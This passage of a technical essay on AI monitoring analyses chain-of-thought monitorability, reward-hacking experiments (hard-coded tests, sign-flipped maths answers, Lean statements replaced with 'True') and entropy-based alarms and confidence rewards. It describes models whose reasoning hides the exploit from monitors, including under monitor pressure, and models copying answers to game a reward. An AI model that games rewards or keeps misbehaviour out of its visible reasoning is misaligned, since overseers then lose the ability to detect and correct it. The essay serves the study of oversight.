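The first term on the right is information about the attribute, and the second is information about everything else in the output. Suppose a model outputs one of four programs with equal probability: a short and a long one that hard-code the answers, and a short and a long one that solve the problem properly.

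| What the reasoning reveals | Information about the output | About hard-coding | About the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Only the program's length | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Only whether it hard-codes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Neither term can be negative, so a monitor can't learn about hard-coding from reasoning that contains no information about the output. Information about the output isn't enough, though, because reasoning that reveals only the program's length also provides 1 bit of it.

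When a model needs written reasoning to solve a task, its output must depend on that reasoning, but the reasoning may still leave out the information a monitor needs. This qualifies the common argument that a monitor will work if the model needs to reason in writing. Positive information about the answer doesn't show that the model needed the reasoning, since a justification of an answer it would have given anyway can also help predict that answer.

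### Information gap and elicitation error

A real monitor has to predict what the model will do and then judge whether it counts as the behaviour in question. Anwar and colleagues call errors in the prediction the information gap, G, and errors in the judgment the elicitation error, E. Both measure how far the monitor's probabilities are from the true ones, in the same way as the excess of cross-entropy over entropy. Together they limit how much accuracy the monitor loses compared with the ideal one:

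loss ≤ √(2(G + E))

For example, suppose that after some reasoning a model hard-codes its program 55% of the time, but the monitor puts the chance at 45%. The monitor judges programs perfectly, so E is zero, and G is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02 nats. The loss can be at most 20 points, and here it is 10, because the monitor guesses "no hard-coding" and is right 45% of the time instead of 55%.

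One response from the experiments illustrates an information gap. The model's reasoning correctly reached 285714, but its final answer was −285714, because the flawed reward accepted any negative number. The monitor received only the sound derivation and classified the response as genuine. It had no information showing that this model often changed the sign at the end.

A test with the monitor Llama-3.1-8B illustrates elicitation error. With its original instructions, the monitor wrongly flagged 53.1% of honest answers to maths problems. With new instructions that described the flaw and required clear evidence, it flagged 13.4%. Only the instructions changed, so they account for the improvement. However, the researchers tuned the new instructions on these same answers, so the improvement may be smaller on other answers.

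Training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs can reduce the information gap, and using the model itself to predict its outputs removes the gap by definition. Clearer instructions or a more capable monitor can reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, but the changed signs in their experiments suggest that the information gap matters too.

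By the same theory, an ideal monitor that reads the output can never do worse than one that reads only the reasoning, because the attribute depends on the output. A real monitor may still do better with the reasoning. For example, a stated plan to hard-code the answers is easier to notice than the hard-coding itself in a long program.

### Experiments with a flawed reward

Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in environments with a deliberate flaw. Exploiting such a flaw to earn an undeserved reward is called reward hacking.

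| Environment | Task | What earns the reward | How to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Write short Python programs | Passing two visible tests | Hard-code the two results |
| BigMath | Solve hard maths problems | The correct answer or any negative number | Give a negative answer |
| Lean4 | Translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language | Code that Lean accepts | Replace the statement with "True" |

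A separate check measured genuine success. It used a third, hidden test for the programs, the correct answer for the maths problems, and a language model's comparison of each Lean translation with the original statement.

The researchers made the flaws easy to find in two environments. They first trained the MBPP model on examples of hard-coded programs, and they told the BigMath model that negative answers earn higher rewards. The results therefore don't show how often a model would discover such flaws unaided.

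The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The monitor, another Qwen2.5 model, received the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. In some runs, the monitored model earned an extra reward when the monitor detected no sign of hacking, which put pressure on the monitored model to keep such signs out of its reasoning.

### A reward for mutual information

Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning that helps predict the output. The training method, GRPO, already generates a group of 16 responses to each prompt, and the new reward uses them to estimate mutual information:

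Î = log π(o | z, x) − log ( (1/16) Σ π(o | zₖ, x) )

The first term contains the probability that the model gives output o after o's own chain of thought, z. The second contains the probability of o averaged over the 16 chains of thought in the group, including z.

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of 15 others. The average is (0.8 + 15 × 0.2)/16 = 0.2375, so the estimate is ln(0.8/0.2375) ≈ 1.21 nats. If the probability were 0.8 after each of the 16, the estimate would be zero. The estimate cannot exceed ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats, so the method underestimates mutual information above this level.

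To get the reward, the program divides the estimate by the output's length in tokens, multiplies it by a constant and caps the result. For MBPP, the constant is 20 and the cap is 0.5. If the output in the example has 20 tokens, the estimate is about 0.061 nats per token. Multiplying by the constant gives 1.21, which exceeds the cap, so the reward is 0.5.

The method doesn't require anyone to label responses as hacked or honest. It probably discourages hacking because a shortcut often leads to the same output regardless of the reasoning. If all 16 responses hard-code the same two results, the estimate for each is close to zero.

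### Results

The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps. "Constant guess" is the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict, calculated from the hacking rate. All values except the mutual information (MI) estimates are percentages.

| Environment | Reward | MI estimate (nats) | Monitor accuracy | Constant guess | Hacking rate | Genuine success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
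| MBPP | Task only | 0.002 | 92.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 3.3 |
| MBPP | Task and monitor | 0.004 | 28.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 25.4 |
| MBPP | Task, monitor and MI | 0.030 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 11.9 | 71.2 |
| BigMath | Task only | −0.116 | 31.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.6 |
| BigMath | Task and monitor | −0.160 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 1.4 |
| BigMath | Task, monitor and MI | 0.069 | 94.3 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| Lean4 | Task only | 0.019 | 16.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 13.6 |
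| Lean4 | Task and monitor | 0.023 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 0.6 |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor and MI | 0.059 | 51.2 | 74.2 | 25.8 | 23.3 |

The mutual information reward greatly reduced hacking in all three environments, even under pressure from the monitor. Genuine success also rose, but stayed below the level of models trained with a flawless reward (78.3% in MBPP, 23.6% in BigMath and 34.1% in Lean4). The method needs careful tuning. In a smaller model, too high a cap led to meaningless outputs that scored well on mutual information.

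The monitor's accuracy is harder to interpret. When hacking is rare, a monitor can score close to 90% by calling every response honest, so high accuracy doesn't prove that it learned much from the reasoning. The monitor's accuracy exceeded that of the constant guess in only one of the nine rows, and by less than a point. Reporting accuracy separately for hacked and honest responses would better show how much the monitor learned from the reasoning.

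Mutual information can also be low when the reasoning is clear. With only the task reward, the MBPP model often wrote openly that it would hard-code the results, and the monitor was right 92.5% of the time, but the mutual information estimate was still close to zero. When nearly every response to a prompt uses the same shortcut, the reasoning can't do much to distinguish one output from another.

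Two of the three BigMath estimates of mutual information are negative, although mutual information can't be. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 or dividing by output length could have distorted the estimates. Anwar and colleagues write that pressure from the monitor lowered mutual information in all three environments, but the final estimates are lower only in BigMath.

Ratings of the reasoning are more direct evidence that it became more informative. The language model GPT-5.4-mini scored how completely the reasoning explained the answer, from 0 to 4. Adding the mutual information reward to the task and monitor rewards raised the score from 1.7 to 2.6 in MBPP and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean4. In BigMath, the score hardly changed (3.27 to 3.33).

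A model could also earn the new reward by copying its output into its reasoning. In Lean4, 53% of the chains of thought contained the complete output, compared with none after training with a flawless reward. Anwar and colleagues interpret these copies as drafts, which the model sometimes revised. Removing all copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two points in every environment, so copying doesn't explain the results.

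In a further test, the larger model GPT-OSS-120B was told that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the mutual information estimate rose by about a quarter. A judge found an explicit attempt to exploit the reward in only about 1% of responses, but the increase in copying shows that telling a model about the reward can change its reasoning.

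### Less informative reasoning without pressure

Reasoning became misleading in BigMath and Lean4 even when the monitor did not affect the reward. In one BigMath problem, the correct ratio of two areas was 1. The model wrote a plausible geometric argument and then answered −1, without mentioning the preference for negative numbers. The monitor classified the response as genuine.

Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the Lean4 experiment with Google's Gemma 4 12B. During training on the task reward alone, the model's hacking rate rose from 5.6% to 83.2%, the monitor's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1%, and the mutual information estimate fell from 0.031 to 0.025 nats. The monitor's final accuracy was close to the share of responses without hacking, about 17%, which suggests that it classified nearly every response as honest.

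A reward that depends only on the output does not train the model to keep its reasoning informative. If a shortcut earns the reward regardless of the reasoning, training can lead the model to output the shortcut while its reasoning still looks like an ordinary solution.

Pressure from a monitor usually made this worse, but not always. When Llama-3.1-8B monitored BigMath with its improved instructions, hacking stayed low in two of three runs. In the third, the model learned to hack nearly every problem, and the monitor did not detect it.

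### Developers' reports on new models

OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text. Anwar and colleagues' reward would not discourage this practice, because the reward uses the model's own probabilities.

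*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* describes three kinds of monitor that OpenAI tested. One sees the chain of thought, another sees the model's actions and outputs, and a "full-context" monitor sees both. OpenAI measures each monitor's recall, the share of misbehaviour it catches. Astra's technical report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Recall doesn't measure mutual information, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall.

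The cause of the decline is disputed. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributes it to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the decline is too large for greater capability alone to explain. Astra also uses a "looped" architecture, which can let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further.

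Anwar and colleagues' framework is compatible with Korbak's explanation. A more capable model can solve more problems without written reasoning, so its final output may depend less on the reasoning it writes. But their experiments show that rewarding only the final output can also make reasoning less informative, so training could be a cause even without direct pressure on the reasoning.

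## How reliable is an alarm based on entropy?

An alarm flags outputs whose score falls on one side of a threshold. If abnormal outputs are rare, very few of the alarms may be correct, even with a good detector. The detector's AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common abnormal outputs are.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose one output in 10,000 is abnormal, and a detector flags 95% of abnormal outputs and 1% of normal ones. If π is the share of abnormal outputs, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is:

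πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to a million outputs. In the last row, a second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Abnormal | Normal | Abnormal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Also flagged by the second check | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |

More than 99% of the detector's alarms are false when it is used alone. Nearly half of the alarms that remain after the second check are correct, but the two checks together miss 14.5% of the abnormal outputs, up from 5% with the detector alone.

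This calculation assumes that the checks make independent errors, meaning a normal output that triggers the first is no more likely than any other to trigger the second. That is doubtful when both checks examine the same text. An error log full of serial numbers has high surprisal under almost any language model, and a classifier may also flag it. If the second check kept 30% of the false alarms, only 2.8% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A check that uses different evidence, such as a record of which files a program changed, is more likely to be independent. Its developers would still have to measure its error rate on the first check's false alarms, because its error rate on normal outputs in general could be much lower.

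Laboratory tests can make an alarm look more reliable than it would be in use, where harmful prompts may be much rarer. Nikolenko and colleagues compared equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, though they describe their entropy trends as a way to study the signal, not as a finished detector. In an evenly split sample like theirs, 99% of the alarms from the detector in the table would be correct. The best signal that Dang and colleagues tested caught 77.3% of jailbreak prompts with a false-positive rate of 4.4%. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 0.2% of that signal's alarms would be correct.

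For half the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the detector in the table would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one normal output in 10,500. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take about 31,500 normal outputs, even if none of them set off a false alarm, whereas Dang and colleagues used 550 harmless prompts.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Developers can set a threshold from normal outputs, for example at a value that only 1% of them exceed. Suppose the average token entropy of normal answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 bits and a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The threshold is then 0.73 bits. If users start asking for more stories and the mean rises to 0.6 bits, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 9%. If a new version of the model lowers the mean to 0.4 bits, false alarms almost disappear, but the alarm probably misses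 more abnormal outputs.

Changes of this size are realistic, since alignment alone can reduce a model's branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. Temperature changes entropy directly. The language of the text also matters, partly because a tokenizer may split the same sentence into more tokens in one language than in another, which lowers the bits per token. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro add that new instructions, answer formats or length limits can shift entropy even when the model's ability stays the same. They recommend retraining Entropy Sentinel, their tool for estimating answer quality, whenever such settings change.

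Normal entropy can also change within one response. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that entropy per token rises as a model generates more text, and attributes the rise to accumulating errors. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor tends to fall during a response. The two results come from different models and sampling methods, so a developer can't assume that entropy will rise or fall without measuring it.

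One remedy is to set separate thresholds for each task and language and update them from recent traffic. Each group then needs enough data to estimate its threshold, because only two of 200 normal outputs lie above the 99th percentile. Recent traffic may also contain the abnormal behaviour that the alarm should detect, and including it would shift the threshold and make the alarm less sensitive to that behaviour.

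Another remedy, used by Dang and colleagues, is to compare the attention entropy of each response with that of its own prompt, because a harmless prompt can spread attention widely and a short malicious one can concentrate it. They subtract the prompt's entropy, and a margin for small fluctuations, from the response's entropy. Harmless responses can still show lasting deviations, so Dang and colleagues use the result to control their defence rather than as a label of harmfulness.

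*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested whether recalibration works without labelled answers. In each of five rounds, the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and was then trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But over four rounds, the average token entropy of its trivia answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. A high-entropy alarm with a threshold set in the first round would have become much less sensitive.

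Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. If the answers are exact samples from its distribution, the expected change is zero, because the expected gradient of log p is the gradient of Σ p, and this sum is always 1. The standard procedure differed from this ideal because it excluded unlikely tokens during sampling and trained on each answer twice. When the researchers sampled from all tokens and trained on each answer once, entropy stayed flat (0.292 and 0.296 nats), but they ran this test only once.

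One way to recalibrate the model is to adjust its temperature after each round until its average entropy on unlabelled questions matches that of the original, calibrated model. For all but one of the training methods tested, the resulting calibration error was within one percentage point of the error after recalibration with labelled answers. For one method that made the model underconfident, this reduced the error from 14.7 to 9.4 points, while recalibration with labels reduced it to 9.1.

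Recalibration can't restore information that the scores have lost. On the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% over the five rounds, and changing the temperature generally can't fix a worse ranking. Matching average entropy also assumes that the questions are about as hard as before. If users started asking harder questions, the method could hide a real rise in uncertainty.

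### When outsiders can't see the data

A company that runs its own model can record every token probability, but its customers and outside researchers depend on what it releases. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro write that most APIs provide log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, but Chauvin and colleagues could get them for only 23% of the models they reached through OpenRouter. Methods that use attention or intermediate layers need access to the model itself. A company can also hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, whose entropy may be very different from the original's.

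Outsiders can instead score the visible text with another model, though the result is a poor substitute for the entropy of the model that wrote it. They can also ask the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, which requires no probabilities but takes several times as much computation. Counting repeated phrases is enough to detect repetition loops. A company could calculate entropy itself and share only summary statistics, but outsiders would have to trust its calculation or find a way to audit it.

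### Harmful output with ordinary entropy

Even with full access, an alarm may be unable to recognise harm. The argument has two premises:

- Entropy and surprisal depend only on the probabilities of tokens.
- Some harmful outputs have the same probabilities as harmless ones.

No threshold on entropy or surprisal can separate a harmless output from a harmful one when the model chooses between them with equal probability. If a model that pays bills gives each of two account numbers a probability of 1/2, the entropy is 1 bit before the choice and the surprisal is 1 bit afterward, whether the money goes to the electricity company or to a thief. A command that deletes a folder can likewise be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on what the folder contains.

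The first premise follows from the definitions. The second is certainly true of some outputs, but how many has to be measured. A model that has learned a harmful habit during training probably gives it a high probability, so the behaviour would have low surprisal. In Dang and colleagues' test, next-token entropy caught only 16% of jailbreak prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues used entropy trends to rank prompts, and harmless prompts often ranked as *more* suspicious than harmful ones in a similar style.

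Rubenbauer and colleagues found evidence that some harmful outputs do have unusual probabilities. In Llama and Mistral models, the first ten tokens after a jailbreak had higher surprisal, possibly because safety training had made harmful answers unfamiliar. The argument is therefore weakest when an attack makes a model act against its training, and strongest when the model has learned the harmful behaviour or when an action is harmful only because of its circumstances. All of these experiments used prompts written to elicit harm, so they don't test how well entropy detects a model that acts harmfully without such a prompt.

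Giving the scoring model more context could help with some of the difficult cases. If the context includes the user's request to pay the electricity company and the company's account number, the model might give that number a probability of 0.9 and an unfamiliar number 0.001, which correspond to surprisals of 0.15 and about 10 bits. But the alarm would also react to legitimate changes of plan, such as a payment to the company's new account. Deciding which changes are legitimate requires a person or a monitor that can interpret the request.

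### Rewarding a model for confidence

A measure can also stop working because developers train a model on it. In 2025, several research teams used entropy or related measures of confidence as a reward. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, called their method RENT. Its reward is the negative of a response's average token entropy:

R = −(1/T) Σ Hₜ

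When the reward is the negative of an answer's average entropy per token, an answer that averages 0.3 nats gets −0.3 and one that averages 0.5 nats gets −0.5. Training therefore favours the first answer even if only the second is correct.

The researchers trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared RENT with a reward that only checks the answer's format, since models can lose points by writing a correct answer in the wrong place. The table shows accuracy in percent. The averages cover five maths and science benchmarks, including GSM8K.

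| Model | Average before training | Average, format reward | Average, RENT | GSM8K, format reward | GSM8K, RENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.2 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 39.3 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.3 | 37.9 | 39.6 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 52.8 | 57.7 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
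| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.1 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 95.7 | 96.7 |

RENT improved every model's average, but the format reward alone produced between a third and two thirds of the gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, even random rewards raised the average to 52.8%. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models.

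*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that training on a single unlabelled example can match or beat reinforcement learning with large amounts of labelled data. The training takes only a few steps, which may be important because longer training to increase confidence often does harm.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models on 7,500 maths problems using three kinds of confidence reward. Most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below their original accuracy. A model specialised in maths kept improving. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only slightly. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark high-entropy positions, became less frequent. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

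This seems to conflict with RENT's results, since all six of its models had received instruction training. The amount of data may partly explain the difference. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded a small Qwen3 model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while the rewarded answers became less accurate. Two of RENT's benchmarks have only 30 and 83 problems.

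He and colleagues also explain why confidence rewards can't be relied on to correct mistakes. If p is the probability of the majority answer and the reward multiplies its weight by c, a full update changes the probability to:

p′ = cp / (cp + 1 − p)

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the right one 35% and all others combined 25%, and c is 2. After one update, the wrong answer has 57% and the right one 25%. After two, they have 73% and 16%, so the model is more confident and less accurate.

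Their experiments mostly fit this account. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average surprisal as a penalty. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's most likely answer was right. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. But training on some problems with wrong answers helped the model solve two other problems.

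With a larger training set, all five of the tested confidence rewards eventually reduced accuracy. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy or surprisal led to repetition, so a low-entropy reward can produce the loops that a low-entropy alarm is supposed to detect.

### Effects on calibration

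Training for confidence can improve a model's accuracy while worsening its calibration. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of ten questions, and that answer is right on seven, so the model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the other three questions, the right answer has a probability of 10%, so a sampled answer is right 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10% = 52% of the time. If training raises the probability of every top answer to nearly 100%, sampled answers will be right about 70% of the time, but confidence will exceed accuracy by about 30 points. Entropy will be close to zero on all ten questions, so an entropy alarm can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

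Prabhudesai and colleagues do not report calibration error. They show that confidence and accuracy rose together during training and conclude that the models are well calibrated overall. Both also rise together in the example, so this evidence isn't enough to establish good calibration. They acknowledge that overconfidence could make their method "fail catastrophically".

Later studies give more direct evidence of the problem. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), self-certainty rose steeply during training while coding performance got worse. A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed the decline but did not stop it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also warns that optimising a model's confidence can make it an increasingly poor indicator of correctness.

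Leaving entropy out of the reward doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary training on correct answers also increases confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on the AIME 2024 maths competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The rise in confidence is informative, but its exact size is hard to interpret because the paper defines confidence as the product of all token probabilities. For a long solution, that product would be far below 0.88, so the figures probably use an average or only part of the response.

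*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at important tokens during training on correctness. Entropy fell in both right and wrong answers, but it fell faster in the wrong ones and ended up lower. After such training, an alarm for high entropy at these tokens would tend to flag right answers before wrong ones. Recalibrating the threshold would not help, because the ranking is reversed.

Training can also improve calibration if the reward includes it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has models state a numerical confidence after their reasoning and rewards them for both accuracy and calibration. It reports better calibration with little loss of accuracy. However, Ma and colleagues found that the same method noticeably reduced accuracy in their tests. They instead rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, which reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128,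 with accuracy similar to that of ordinary training.

Entropy can serve as a training target without being minimised. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model to express uncertainty that matched calibrated values derived from entropy. The model's calibration error on trivia and search questions fell from 42.0% to 7.2%, and the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.519 to 0.815. The reward favours accurate estimates of uncertainty, so the model does not earn more by overstating its confidence.

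### Entropy as a cheap first filter

An alarm can save a lot of work even when most of the outputs it flags are normal. In the example at the start of this section, the detector flags 10,094 of a million outputs, including 95 of the 100 abnormal ones. A random selection of the same size would contain about one abnormal output. If a careful review by a language model costs one cent per output, reviewing everything costs $10,000, while reviewing only the flagged outputs costs about $101, plus the cost of the filter.

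The filter can be very cheap to run because the model calculates token probabilities anyway. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro note that the cost of judging responses with another language model grows in proportion to traffic, so companies usually judge only a small share of responses. Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities to check whether a model has changed, which costs only $0.14 a year.

A filter can also flag whole categories of requests for review. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested whether Entropy Sentinel could identify the four chat categories, out of 11, that a language model judge had rated lowest. The AUROC was 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for Phi-3.5-Mini, but 0.50 for Qwen3-4B and 0.25 for the smallest Ministral model. Only the first two results were statistically clear. A company would therefore have to test the filter on its own model and traffic before using it to decide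 what to review. The filter also learns from the judge's scores, so it can reproduce the judge's biases.

The abnormal outputs that a filter misses are hard to find. In the example, five remain among about 990,000 unflagged outputs, so a random check of 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. Developers can estimate the detection rate by adding known abnormal outputs to the traffic, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of abnormal behaviour they included.
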